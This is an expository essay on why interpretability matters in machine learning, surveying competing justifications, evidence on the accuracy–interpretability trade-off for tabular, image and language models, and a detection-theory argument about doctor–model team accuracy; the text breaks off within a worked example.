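# Why Interpretability Matters in Machine Learning: The Competing Justifications and How They Are Tested

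## What is interpretability, and why does it need a justification?

Interpretability is the degree to which a person can understand how a machine-learning model reaches its outputs. A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its rules from examples. It might, for instance, learn to estimate a new patient's risk from the records and outcomes of past patients. Hospitals, lenders and courts use such models in decisions about people, and many of the models work in ways that nobody, including their builders, can follow. Research on making models easier to understand has grown along with their use. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, counted more than 20,000 publications related to the subject in the preceding five years.

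A doctor in an intensive care unit might see on a screen that a patient has a high risk of cardiac arrest. That prediction could come from either of two quite different models. *Stop comparing spells* (2026), a paper defending mechanistic reasoning in medicine, compares them using invented figures. One model uses five measurements (heart rate variability, trends in breathing rate and blood pressure, lactate, and temperature) and identifies 75% of the patients who are about to have a cardiac arrest. The other combines hundreds of variables in ways that are hard to interpret fully, and identifies 85%.

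The five-variable model is interpretable, meaning it is simple or structured enough for a person to understand directly. The doctor can see that the score is high because lactate has risen and blood pressure is falling, and she can discount it if she knows the laboratory spoiled the blood sample. The larger model is a black box, whose outputs she can see but whose workings she cannot follow. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin writes that a model may be a black box because it is too complicated for anyone to follow or because its owner keeps it secret.

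A hospital that prefers the larger model can add a post hoc explanation, an account of the model's output produced by a separate method after training. One method lists the measurements that did most to raise the patient's score. Another produces a saliency map, which shades the regions of an X-ray where a change would most alter the output. A third fits a simple model that imitates the black box on similar cases. None of these methods changes the black box, so the hospital keeps its 85%, but the explanation may misdescribe how the model works. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, points out in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that moving a single pixel can produce a very different saliency map. Rudin distrusts post hoc explanations altogether, and also disputes the assumption that an interpretable model must be less accurate.

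Lipton distinguishes three kinds of understanding that people mean when they call a model transparent. A person may be able to hold the whole model in mind and work through every step of a prediction in reasonable time. Each part of the model may have an intuitive meaning, as when one branch of a decision tree represents "patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Or a mathematician may be able to prove that the training procedure will settle on a unique answer. A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. A linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, has well-understood training, but nobody can hold one with thousands of inputs in mind. Its weights can also be misleading. For example, the weight linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative depending on whether the data also record old age, infancy or weak immunity. A very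 deep decision tree may be harder to follow than a small neural network.

Interpretability has no settled formal definition. Doshi-Velez and Kim define it as the ability to explain or present something in understandable terms to a human, but concede that a formal definition of explanation remains elusive. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, a 2026 survey, still finds no formal definition for the field. In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue that, on the standard philosophical accounts of explanation, a neural network's output has an explanation like any other event, and that the explanation remains one however complex it becomes. In their view, people lack an explanation they can understand, and interpretation produces one from the explanation that already exists.

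### When the stated objective leaves something out

If a hospital wants an interpretable model, somebody has to build a simpler model or a method that explains a complex one, doctors have to spend minutes reading the result, and the hospital may give up some accuracy. A doctor could also do quite well by relying on a model with a good record and never asking how it works. So anyone who asks for interpretability should explain what benefit it brings.

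Doshi-Velez and Kim offer the best-known general answer. They first grant that many systems do not need interpretability. They write that explanation is unnecessary where unacceptable results have no significant consequences, or where people have studied the problem and validated the system in real use thoroughly enough to trust its decisions, even though it is imperfect. Their examples are advertising servers, the sorting of mail by postal code and aircraft collision avoidance. The aircraft example shows that high stakes alone do not make explanation necessary.

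In their view, the need for interpretability arises because people have stated the problem incompletely. Developers train a model to do well on a measurable objective, such as the share of deaths it predicts correctly. If that objective covered everything the hospital wanted, the model's score would be all the hospital needed to know. Usually it covers only part, so a model can score well and still do badly on the rest, and measuring the stated objective won't reveal this. A person who can see the model's reasoning can compare it with goals that nobody managed to write down.

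The argument depends on the difference between incompleteness and uncertainty. If developers train a risk model on only two hundred patients, its estimates are uncertain, but a statistician can put a range around them and reason about it. If they train the model to predict death when the hospital wanted to know who would benefit from treatment, the estimates may be precise and the range narrow, but the range doesn't measure the error of predicting the wrong outcome.

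Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations of this kind. In science, the goal is knowledge, which nobody can define completely. In safety, engineers cannot list every circumstance in which a complex system might fail. In ethics, a lender may want fair decisions but be unable to reduce fairness to a formula, or may guard against the biases it has thought of and miss others. Researchers have found gender bias in language systems, for example, though nobody set out to build it in. An objective may also be a stand-in for the real goal, as when a clinical system is designed to lower cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep taking the drug. Finally, two goals may each be clear while the trade-off between them is not, as with privacy and the quality of predictions.

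Lipton illustrates this argument with an example from Caruana and colleagues, who described a model that predicted the risk of death from pneumonia and gave a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. The pattern in the data was presumably real, because doctors treated asthmatic patients more aggressively and fewer of them died. But a hospital that used the score to decide who needed urgent care might have given these patients low priority and so removed the treatment that had kept them alive. The stated objective was to predict deaths under existing care, and this objective did not account for how the predictions would change that care. Anyone who knew some medicine could read the model and see that something was wrong.

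The argument shows that we need some check besides the score, but not that explanation is the best one. Doshi-Velez and Kim claim only that explanations are one way to make the gaps visible. They also note that researchers in privacy and some parts of fairness have formalized their criteria and have since made progress without interpretability. A tester could also have found the asthma fault by comparing the model's scores for patients with and without asthma. Someone reading the model, however, could find the fault without suspecting asthma beforehand. How useful that is depends on how often people actually notice such faults.

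### Five motives, and some conflicts between them

Lipton similarly argued that people ask for interpretability when a model's training objective does not match what matters in real use. He then reviewed the literature to see what they wanted it for and found five goals: trust, causality, transferability, informativeness, and fair and ethical decisions.

Trust is the most common justification and the least clear. If it means confidence that the model will perform well, sufficient accuracy is enough to justify it, and interpretability adds nothing. Trust may instead mean that the doctor feels more at ease, which doesn't necessarily help the patient. It may also mean a willingness to hand over control, in which case it matters which cases the model gets wrong. If the model errs only where doctors would err too, handing over control makes the results no worse.

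The other motives are more definite. Researchers who care about causality look in a model for hints about what causes what, such as a link between smoking and lung cancer. An unobserved common cause can produce the same link, and only further study can show which explanation is right. Transferability concerns whether a model will still work under conditions absent from its training data, and the asthma case is an example of this concern. A model is informative if it gives the person making a decision useful information beyond its output. It can do this without revealing how it works, for instance by retrieving similar past patients. Fairness is a motive because a court cannot determine from a model's accuracy whether a prediction of reoffending discriminates by race.

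Lipton objects that these aims are "diverse and occasionally discordant", while papers call models interpretable as though the word named one property. Doctors may trust a transparent model more than an opaque one that would do more for their patients, so the aim of gaining their trust can conflict with the aim of improving health care. A developer who tunes explanations until users find them convincing may produce plausible but false ones, which could mislead someone investigating discrimination. Lipton compares this with hiring and college admissions, where praise for an applicant's leadership or originality has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

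In a later essay, *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017), Lipton examined the standard story behind such papers, in which a doctor refuses to act on a neural network's prediction without an explanation. Lipton observed that few researchers who repeat this story have asked doctors what they want. Explanation methods may be unable to meet some demands. For example, no explanation of how a statistical model works will satisfy loan applicants who insist that whatever judges them should know what a loan is. Other complaints about neural networks apply equally to simple models, which also fail to distinguish essential correlations from spurious ones. Lipton also criticized the opposing argument, that human decisions are uninterpretable too and machines should face no stricter demand, noting that people who make it still ask one another for explanations every day.

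### Krishnan's challenge

The philosopher Maya Krishnan drew a stronger conclusion in *Against Interpretability* (2020). The first part of her argument is that "interpretable" and related terms have no precise meaning for algorithms, so nobody can judge whether a technical property, such as having few variables, makes an algorithm interpretable. Part of the problem is that people want to understand different things. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper, Krishnan distinguishes the causes of an output from its justification. A trace of the activity inside a neural network shows the causes. Giving it to someone who wants to know whether a diagnosis is right would be like answering "Why do you think so?" by describing one's neurons firing.

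The second part matters more for justifying interpretability. Krishnan argues that people who complain of a black box often want interpretability as a means to something else, such as a justified decision or the absence of discrimination. Those ends can be stated without mentioning interpretability, and there may be several ways to reach them. Describing the problem as a lack of interpretability mistakes one possible solution for the problem and "artificially constrains the solution space". For example, a lender worried about discrimination could, without interpreting the model, compare refusals and defaults across groups of applicants or examine how it collected its training data.

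Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, think she reaches her conclusion too quickly and give two replies. The first is that interpretability may have value in itself, since understanding is often taken to be among the ultimate goals of science. They weaken this reply by noting that scientists seek to understand phenomena they find worth studying, which need not include every model. The second is that interpretability may be an all-purpose means, like money, which people want without a particular purchase in mind because it will serve purposes they cannot yet name. This is a good partial answer, and it fits the incompleteness argument well, because a general-purpose check is more useful than a set of specific ones when nobody can list what the objective left out. But money is useful because shops accept it, and it still has to be shown, separately for each goal, whether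 understanding a model improves safety, fairness or diagnosis. Beisbart and Räz themselves recommend that philosophers specify the ends more exactly.

Krishnan did not claim a decisive case for dropping the concept, and Erasmus and colleagues reasonably object that the existence of other solutions is no reason to stop defining this one. She is better read as proposing a test of whether interpretability does a given job better than the alternatives, with similar drawbacks. Others apply much the same standard. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) treat interpretability methods as one possible set of tools whose usefulness researchers have to prove, and compare them to a doctor's instruments. An X-ray can show a fracture and a heart-rate monitor can detect an irregular rhythm, but neither lets the doctor "understand" the patient's health in general. In *The Allure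 of Simplicity*, Grote argues that opacity in medical models is a problem to the extent that it makes it harder to ensure that a model works beyond the data it learned from, or to get good decisions from clinician and machine together.

The alternatives to interpretability depend on the job. A hospital that wants confidence in a risk score can run a trial, and one that worries the score won't work on its own patients can test it on them first. A doctor who wants more information might gain as much from a well-calibrated probability (one where about 30% of the patients given a 30% risk go into cardiac arrest) as from a list of influential measurements. A scientist looking for causes can run an experiment. Justifying interpretability requires showing that it improves on these alternatives, not just on having no check at all.

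### Five justifications and their evidence

Five arguments for interpretability are specific enough to put to this test. The detection-theory argument is that a person and a model make fewer errors in their joint decisions when the model provides more than a bare verdict. This would benefit both the person and those affected by the decisions, and the evidence would be a rise in team accuracy, which is how often the final decision is right when a person decides with the model's help. The decision-theoretic argument values an explanation by how much it improves the expected result of a specified decision. The explanation therefore serves whoever makes that decision, and testing the argument means comparing the results they can expect with and without it. The fault-finding argument is that interpretability reveals errors, biases or hidden aims that testing a model's outputs misses. Developers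 and auditors would benefit most, and the best evidence would be faults they found by studying a model's workings after a comparable effort at testing had failed to find them.

The remaining two justifications do not depend on interpretability leading to better decisions. One is that people affected by a decision, such as a refused loan applicant, deserve reasons for it. Experiments cannot settle that moral claim, but they can show whether an explanation conveys the reasons or only sounds as if it does. The other is that understanding a model gives us knowledge of the model or of the world it learned from. Scientists are the first to benefit, and the evidence for this justification is findings that hold up in independent tests.

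Evidence also varies in how closely the test matches the real task. Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish three levels. The most direct and most demanding studies have real users do the real task, such as doctors making diagnoses, and measure whether they do it better. These studies should also include explanations written by other people as a comparison. Less demanding studies give lay people a simplified task, such as predicting the model's output from an explanation and an input, or saying what would have to change for the output to be different. A participant may predict a model's outputs perfectly, including its mistakes, and still be no better at deciding when to reject them. The least demanding studies involve no people and score the model on a formal proxy for interpretability, such as how few variables it uses. This score is informative only if someone has already shown that the proxy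 tracks what people can do with the model.

The word "detection" has one sense in the detection-theory argument and another in discussions of a model's faults. In statistics, detection means deciding between hypotheses on noisy evidence. The doctor has to judge whether this patient is about to arrest, and she can err by missing an arrest or by raising a false alarm. In fault finding, detection means discovering a defect in the model, such as the reversed effect of asthma. A method can help with one kind of detection and not the other. An explanation might help doctors spot more arrests while the model works properly, yet leave them no better at noticing when it has gone wrong. A method that lets an auditor find a serious defect after a month of studying the model's workings might be of no use to a doctor who has two minutes at the bedside.

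## Do interpretable models have to be less accurate?

The hospital in the opening example misses ten more cardiac arrests in every hundred if it chooses the five-variable model. That gap is invented, but many people in machine learning believe that real interpretable models must also make more errors. If they are right, every justification for interpretability has to outweigh those additional errors. Otherwise, a hospital that put in the effort to build an interpretable model could often have one with little or no loss of accuracy.

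Part of the belief is certainly true. Call the set of all models a developer could choose H, and the set of those a person could understand H_I. Every model in H_I is also in H, so the best model in H must be at least as accurate as the best model in H_I:

lowest error in H ≤ lowest error in H_I

Restricting the choice of models to interpretable ones cannot raise the best achievable accuracy. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, point out that this is true however "interpretable" is defined, because it is true of any restriction. The best interpretable model may still be as accurate as the best model overall. Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, states that a trade-off exists only if none of the models whose error is within some small margin of the best is interpretable.

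The inequality does not apply to most post hoc explanations, because a hospital that adds one to its black box has not restricted its choice of model.

### The price of interpretability

In *The Price of Interpretability* (2019), Bertsimas, Jaillet and colleagues propose a way to measure the loss in accuracy. They treat a model as a series of steps that a person reads, where a step might be one coefficient of a linear model or one split of a decision tree. In the simplest version of their scheme, a model's complexity is the smallest number of steps needed to build it. A developer can then find the most accurate model for each number of steps. The price of interpretability is the accuracy lost by stopping at a given number.

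In one of their examples, a linear model estimates a child's age from height and weight with a mean squared error of 0.25. Their figures imply that the best model using height alone would have an error of about 0.42, so leaving out weight adds about 0.17 to the error.

The example also shows that the loss in accuracy depends on what counts as interpretable. The two-variable model gives weight a negative coefficient, because a child who is heavy for a given height tends to be younger. Someone who reads the weight coefficient first will get the false impression that heavier children are younger in general. Bertsimas and colleagues therefore develop further measures that account for the model's accuracy at each step as well as the number of steps. Any estimate of the accuracy lost thus applies only to one definition of interpretability and one data set.

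### Why a restriction can improve accuracy

The inequality compares the best models in each set, but a developer doesn't know which model is best. She has a sample of past patients and picks the model that fits them. Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard result from statistical learning theory to split the error of the model she ends up with into two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

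Approximation error is the error of the best model in the set a modeler chooses from. Estimation error is the extra error that results when her limited sample leads her to choose a different model, typically one that fits chance patterns in the sample. Restricting the set raises approximation error or leaves it unchanged, but it may lower estimation error.

Suppose that limiting the hospital to interpretable models adds 2 percentage points of approximation error but cuts estimation error from 6 points to 1. Total excess error, measured against the best possible black box, falls from 6 points to 3, so the interpretable model is more accurate. If the hospital had sixteen times as many patients, and estimation error shrank in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, as in the standard bound, both estimation errors would fall to a quarter. Total excess error would then be 1.5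 points for the black box and 2.25 for the interpretable model, making the black box more accurate.

| Training data | Excess error of black box | Excess error of interpretable model |
|---|---|---|
| Original sample | 0 + 6 = 6 points | 2 + 1 = 3 points |
| Sixteen times as many patients | 0 + 1.5 = 1.5 points | 2 + 0.25 = 2.25 points |

With these invented numbers, the black box becomes the more accurate model once the hospital has a little over six times its original data. Only the amount of data has changed, so two researchers with different amounts could report opposite findings about the trade-off and both be right.

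Estimation error depends on how flexible the set of models is relative to the amount of data. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that models in the set can label in every possible way. A set with a high VC dimension can fit almost any pattern in a small sample, including chance patterns. The standard bound on estimation error grows with the square root of the ratio of the VC dimension to the number of examples. The VC dimension of H_I is never higher than that of H.

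With far more data than the larger set of models needs, estimation error is negligible for both sets, so the interpretable model does worse if its approximation error is higher and equally well otherwise. With a moderate amount of data, restricting the choice to interpretable models may reduce overfitting enough to offset any increase in approximation error. That benefit may disappear when the larger set contains a nearly perfect model and the interpretable set does not, because estimation error in the larger set can then shrink much faster than the square-root rate.

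Dziugaite and colleagues add that an accurate interpretable model may exist even when no one has a practical way to find it. For example, a diagnostic rule might consist of three lists of conditions and classify a patient as positive if she meets every condition on any one list. People can read such a rule, but finding one that fits the data is believed to be computationally intractable in general. A developer can efficiently find a rule that fits just as well if she allows it to be a very long chain of conditions.

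Their analysis relies on some strong simplifications, such as treating every model as either interpretable or not. It shows that theory alone cannot settle whether there is a trade-off, so experience with real data is also needed.

### Rudin's case

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, and she thinks experience mostly supports her. Her main claim is about structured data with meaningful features, meaning tables with columns for things like age or blood pressure. She writes that when such data is well prepared, there is often no significant difference in performance between complex methods and much simpler ones.

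She directs much of her criticism at a chart from a 2016 funding announcement by DARPA, the US defence research agency, which shows accuracy falling smoothly as explainability rises. The chart is not based on data, and its axes have no units. She asks whether it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018 and blame interpretability for the difference in accuracy.

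Rudin also objects to comparing methods on a fixed dataset, because in practice analysts look at a model's results, find problems in the data and try again. She worked on a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, using records that went back to the 1890s. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1%. Interpreting the results and reprocessing the data brought much larger gains, and the most accurate models the team found were sparse ones, which use few variables. This is a good argument for using an interpretable model during development, but a weaker one for deploying it, since a developer can also train a black box on the improved data.

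Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again, based on more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a rule list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County, Florida, the two had similar rates of false positives and false negatives. This mostly shows that the courts gained no accuracy by buying a secret model. It doesn't test very well whether complexity improves accuracy because, by Rudin's own account, experts designed COMPAS without a standard machine-learning algorithm, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it.

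A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is better evidence. The organizers told entrants to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. A team that included Rudin submitted an interpretable model instead, and she reports that the interpretable and black-box models performed equally well on the data.

Rudin uses the Rashomon set to explain why accurate interpretable models should exist in so many fields. This is the set of models whose accuracy is close to the best, and Fazelpour uses the same set to define the trade-off. Many different models often fit a finite dataset about equally well. Random forests, neural networks and other methods work quite differently but frequently reach about the same accuracy on a problem, which Rudin takes as a sign of this. The larger and more varied the set, the more likely it is to include a model that someone can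 understand.

She presents this as a theory that she suspects is right, and that seems about the right level of confidence. A set of equally accurate models may contain a million neural networks with different weights but no short rule list. Models with the same overall accuracy may also make their mistakes on different people, so they are not interchangeable. Still, when several unrelated methods reach the same accuracy, a developer has good reason to look for an interpretable model before assuming that it would do worse.

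How far does the claim extend as models get smaller? CORELS looks for the rule list that minimizes

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

where λ is the error a developer will accept to remove one rule. Suppose a list of six rules misclassifies 30% of cases and a list of three misclassifies 32%. With λ at 0.01 the totals are 0.36 and 0.35, so the algorithm picks the shorter list and gives up two points of accuracy. Rudin acknowledges that anyone can create a trade-off by removing parts of a model until it gets worse. So she doesn't claim that extreme sparsity is free. Her disagreement with the conventional view is over whether a model has to be that small to be useful.

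### Comparisons on tables

Older evidence supports her view of tabular data. According to *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020), the statistician David Hand showed more than 15 years earlier that simple models often achieved over 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. That is impressive for simple models, though the remaining gap might matter a good deal in a hospital.

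The best recent comparison is probably *TabArena*, by Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025). They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier research, kept the 51 that represented real prediction tasks and met their other standards, and tested 16 kinds of model. One was the explainable boosting machine, a type of generalized additive model. An additive model adds up a contribution from each variable, and each contribution can follow a curve of any shape, not just the straight line of a linear model (Rudin and colleagues, *Interpretable Machine Learning*). A doctor can look at the curve for age, see where risk starts to climb, and do the same for every other variable.

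Erickson and colleagues rate models with the Elo system from chess, in which a model with a 400-point lead is expected to win about 91% of comparisons. After tuning, CatBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, scored 1475, compared with 1236 for the explainable boosting machine and 882 for linear models. CatBoost should therefore beat the explainable boosting machine on about four datasets in five. But the explainable boosting machine scored higher than a tuned random forest (1150), which is also a black box.

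Elo counts wins regardless of their size, and the gaps on individual datasets vary widely. The table compares tuned models on seven of the 51 datasets. The first five rows use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so higher is better. The last two use root mean squared error, where lower is better.

| Task | Linear model | Explainable boosting machine | Best tuned black box |
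|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.831 | 0.839 | 0.842 |
| Credit risk (German data) | 0.780 | 0.782 | 0.795 |
| Credit card default | 0.745 | 0.783 | 0.788 |
| Customers leaving ("churn") | 0.816 | 0.924 | 0.932 |
| Employee access at Amazon | 0.848 | 0.841 | 0.883 |
| Diamond prices (error) | 1,143 | 614 | 521 |
| Airfoil noise (error) | 4.75 | 1.96 | 1.11 |

On the medical and credit tasks, the explainable boosting machine comes within about a point of the best black box. This comparison slightly favours the black boxes, because the last column shows the best of a dozen candidates, chosen after the results were known. On the churn data, a linear model does far worse than a black box, but letting it fit curves closes more than nine-tenths of the gap. Anyone who had tested only the linear model would have greatly overestimated how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable model.

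On the airfoil data, by contrast, the additive model's error is about 75% larger than the best black box's. This is probably because noise depends on how air speed, angle and wing shape combine, and a model that adds up separate effects captures such combinations poorly. There is no obvious way to tell in advance which datasets will show such a large gap in accuracy.

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets to learn how to choose a method for a given dataset. Explainable boosting machines and symbolic regression (which searches for a formula that fits the data) usually performed best at predicting numbers, and characteristics of the dataset helped to predict which method would win. For predicting categories, there was no stable ranking and those characteristics helped little. The comparison included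 no black boxes, so it doesn't measure the trade-off directly, but it does suggest that a developer who finds one interpretable method inaccurate has learned little about the others. Methods designed to produce very compact models also took significantly longer to train, which fits the theoretical point about computation.

Like the other benchmarks, TabArena tests models on data drawn from the same source as their training data, which is a limitation that matters for the argument from incomplete objectives. A pneumonia model that had learned to treat asthma as protective would score well on such a test, because the pattern also holds in the test data. Correcting the fault might lower its score. Some of a black box's accuracy gain on a benchmark could come from such patterns, and the benchmark can't measure how much.

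### When the measure of accuracy changes the answer

*It's Just Not That Simple* (Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues, 2022) tested the trade-off on two public policy problems. In one, a school wants to identify students likely to fail so it can offer them tutoring. In the other, a county wants to identify expensive houses for its tax assessors to inspect. The researchers trained three kinds of black box and four kinds of interpretable model for each problem.

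On both problems, the best black box predicted 89% of cases correctly and the best interpretable model 88%. But the county can inspect only a quarter of the houses, so accuracy matters most for those with the highest scores. Bell and colleagues therefore also measured precision among the 25% of cases with the highest scores. For students, the best models of each type tied at 77%. For houses, the best black box reached 85% and the best interpretable model 78%, a much larger gap than in overall accuracy. Assessors using the interpretable model would make about seven more wasted visits in every hundred.

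The student result may understate the gap in accuracy, because the data on absences and past failures included the year that the models were predicting, which made the task easier for all of them. The researchers also didn't include an additive model with curves, which might have done better on the houses.

They also tested whether the interpretable models were easier to understand. They recruited 168 people who worked in education and 168 from the property business, and asked them to predict a model's output for a given case and name the model's most important variable. On average, participants did no better with interpretable models than with black boxes. Those who saw a decision tree often chose the variable at the top, even when the accompanying information showed that another was more important. Some participants misunderstood the question about the most important variable, and neither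 task measures whether people make better decisions. Still, the result challenges both sides of the debate, which assume that a linear model or a small tree is easier to understand. A county might give up accuracy to use an interpretable model and find that its assessors understand it no better than a black box.

### Models that borrow from black boxes

Some recent work tries to avoid choosing between accuracy and interpretability. It starts from tabular foundation models, which are pretrained neural networks that can make predictions on a new table without further training. These are among the most accurate models for tables, but it is hard to follow how they reach their predictions.

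*Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression* (2026) replaces the last stage of such a network with a weighted average of past outcomes. A doctor could see, for example, that a patient's predicted risk came mainly from twelve earlier patients, and how much each one counted. Across 55 datasets, the method was right 82.88% of the time, within 0.2% of the original network.

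Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning*, instead use a neural network to build a linear formula for each case. They first fit one linear model to the network's predictions for the whole dataset. For each new case, they use the network to find similar past cases and fit a second linear model to the first model's errors on those cases. Adding the two models' coefficients gives the formula that makes the prediction, so the explanation always matches the model. Over 386 evaluations, the method trailed the network by 1.1 percentage points, and it beat CatBoost in 266 of them.

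A third approach, *XNNTab* (2025), builds a neural network around a sparse autoencoder, which splits the network's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. It matched XGBoost, another strong tree-based black box, on two datasets and scored slightly lower on three others.

These losses in accuracy are small, but the methods are less interpretable than a rule list. In the first two, a network that nobody can follow still determines which past patients count as similar. Eisenberg and colleagues say that their coefficients do not explain how the variables affect that selection. A doctor can check the arithmetic for one patient and see which measurements raised the score, but she can't read the whole model in advance to look for something like the asthma fault, because the formula changes from one patient to the next.

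### Can a model be too simple to be fair?

Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan's *Simplicity Creates Inequity* (2019) adds a fairness objection to the one about overall errors. They proved that, within their mathematical framework, for every simple prediction rule there is a more complex one that is both more efficient and more favourable to a disadvantaged group.

Suppose a lender ranks applicants only by income band. In the middle band, 80% of applicants would repay. In the low band, a third have spotless payment records and would repay 90% of the time, while the rest would repay 60% of the time, for an average of 70%. The simple rule ranks everyone in the low band below everyone in the middle band. If the lender also looks at payment records, it can move the low-band applicants with spotless records ahead of the middle band. More loans get repaid, and if a disadvantaged group is concentrated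 in the low band, more of its members get loans.

Their second result is that simplicity can create a reason to discriminate. Suppose that knowing an applicant's group would not improve the lender's predictions when it already has payment records. If the lender drops the records to keep the rule simple, group membership may indicate what they would have shown, and the lender can improve its predictions by counting that membership against applicants.

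This is a serious objection to crude scoring rules, and comparisons of average accuracy don't answer it, but it is less damaging to interpretability in general. The proof assumes that the lender knows the true repayment rate for every type of applicant, so it deals only with approximation error. A real lender has to estimate those rates, and its estimates will be worst for small groups, where a complex model has few examples to learn from. A more complex rule can also still be easy to understand. The lender in the example needs only one more variable. The argument supports adding useful detail to a simple model, and the result may be far from a black box. It also gives developers a reason to compare error rates by group when they choose between models. Bell and colleagues found that accuracy on the school problem varied with students' sex and their parents' education, but did not explore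 the difference further.

### Images and language

A pixel means nothing by itself, unlike most columns in a medical table, and what a word contributes to a sentence depends on the words around it. A rule list over individual pixels would be both inaccurate and unreadable. The strongest systems for images and language are large neural networks, and no scoring sheet or additive model is nearly as good at answering questions or translating a document.

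Approximation and estimation error may explain why the balance is different here. An interpretable model can make up for higher approximation error only by lowering estimation error, and developers train these systems on so much data that there is probably less estimation error to remove. Any model simple enough to read also has a very large approximation error.

Rudin accepts that deep learning has brought major gains in computer vision and that sparsity makes no sense for pixels, but she argues that developers can still build some interpretability into a network. Her example is an image classifier that compares parts of a new picture with typical parts of training pictures. To identify a bird as a clay-coloured sparrow, it matches the head, throat and feathers to stored examples and adds up the similarities. Rudin reported in 2019 that such networks were about as accurate as the ones they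 were built from. Like the hybrid methods for tables, though, they make only the final stage readable, so a person can see that the network rated two throats as similar but not why.

### What to expect from each kind of data

For tables with meaningful columns, the evidence supports trying a good interpretable model first, and an additive model with curves is a better candidate than a linear one. On many medical and financial tasks, the interpretable model will lose around a point of accuracy or less, and with little data it may lose none. On some tables the loss is large, and the only reliable way to find out is to train a strong black box too and compare the two on the measure that matters for the decision. Rudin suggests requiring organizations that introduce black boxes to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same problem. That rule seems sensible even if one doubts her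 wider argument, because it replaces a general belief about trade-offs with a measurement on the problem at hand.

For images, developers can make part of a network's reasoning visible, perhaps with little loss of accuracy, but no fully readable model is competitive with the best networks. Language systems would lose most of their abilities without a large network, so people who want to understand these networks have to study them after training.

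The ten-point gap in the invented hospital example now looks rather large for tabular data. Before accepting it, the hospital should ask whether the five-variable score was the best interpretable model available or just the smallest. The gap also compares models working alone, whereas patients are affected by team accuracy, the accuracy of doctor and model together.

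## Can a model that tells people more lead to better joint decisions?

A doctor who uses a risk model has also examined the patient, and may have noticed something that nobody could enter in a database. If a model that tells her more helps her make better use of what she knows, interpretability may be worth having even if it makes the model somewhat less accurate. In *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?*, Varshney, Khanduri and colleagues (2018) used detection theory to state this argument mathematically, in reply to people who held that only the model's accuracy matters.

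### A model and a doctor as two sensors

Varshney and colleagues borrow from distributed detection, the engineering theory of how sensors can jointly detect something, such as an aircraft, while exchanging only short messages. They treat the model as the first sensor and the doctor as the second. Y is 1 if the patient is about to have a cardiac arrest and 0 if not. The model receives X₁, the measurements in the record, and sends a message to the doctor, who combines it with her own observation X₂ and decides.

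To form the message, the model computes a likelihood ratio:

Λ(X₁) = probability of X₁ when Y = 1 ÷ probability of X₁ when Y = 0

A ratio of 10 means that these measurements are ten times as common before an arrest as otherwise. A quantizer then divides the range of possible ratios into k bands and reports only which band the ratio falls in. When k = 2, the doctor gets only a yes-or-no verdict, which represents a black box. A larger k gives her more detail and represents an interpretable model. Varshney and colleagues are thinking of decision trees and rule sets, whose branches and rules also divide cases into groups.

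They assume that X₁ and X₂ are conditionally independent. Among patients who are about to arrest, the model's measurements don't help predict what the doctor will observe, and the same holds among the other patients. The doctor can then multiply the ratio for the message by the ratio for her own observation. If the two classes are equally likely and both errors are equally bad, she should predict an arrest when the product exceeds 1, and no other rule makes fewer errors. Under the same assumption, the best message of a given length reports which band the likelihood ratio falls in. This result was already known, and *Decentralized Data Reduction with Quantization Constraints* (2013) derives it from a more general one.

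Finally, they assume that the true probabilities are known, not estimated from a sample. Interpretable models and black boxes are then equally accurate, so the theorem compares their messages and does not address the dispute over accuracy.

### A worked example

Suppose the model reports one of four levels, with these invented probabilities:

| Level | Probability before an arrest | Probability otherwise | Likelihood ratio |
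|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 10 |

Arrests and non-arrests are equally likely. The model alone is right 80% of the time, because levels 3 and 4 together have a probability of 0.80 before an arrest. The doctor alone is right 70% of the time, so her opinion has a ratio of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.3.

If the model gives only a verdict, that verdict has a ratio of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4. This always outweighs the 2.3 from the doctor's own observation, so she should accept every verdict. Team accuracy is then 80%, and her observation adds nothing. Moving the verdict's cutoff doesn't help. If the model reported only whether the patient was at level 4, team accuracy would be at most about 76%.

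With all four levels, she should still accept the model's view at levels 1 and 4, where the evidence is ten to one. At levels 2 and 3 it is only two to one, so she should follow her own opinion. Before an arrest, the model reports level 4 half the time, and she is right. It reports level 2 or 3 another 45% of the time, and she is right in 70% of those cases:

0.50 + 0.45 × 0.70 = 0.815

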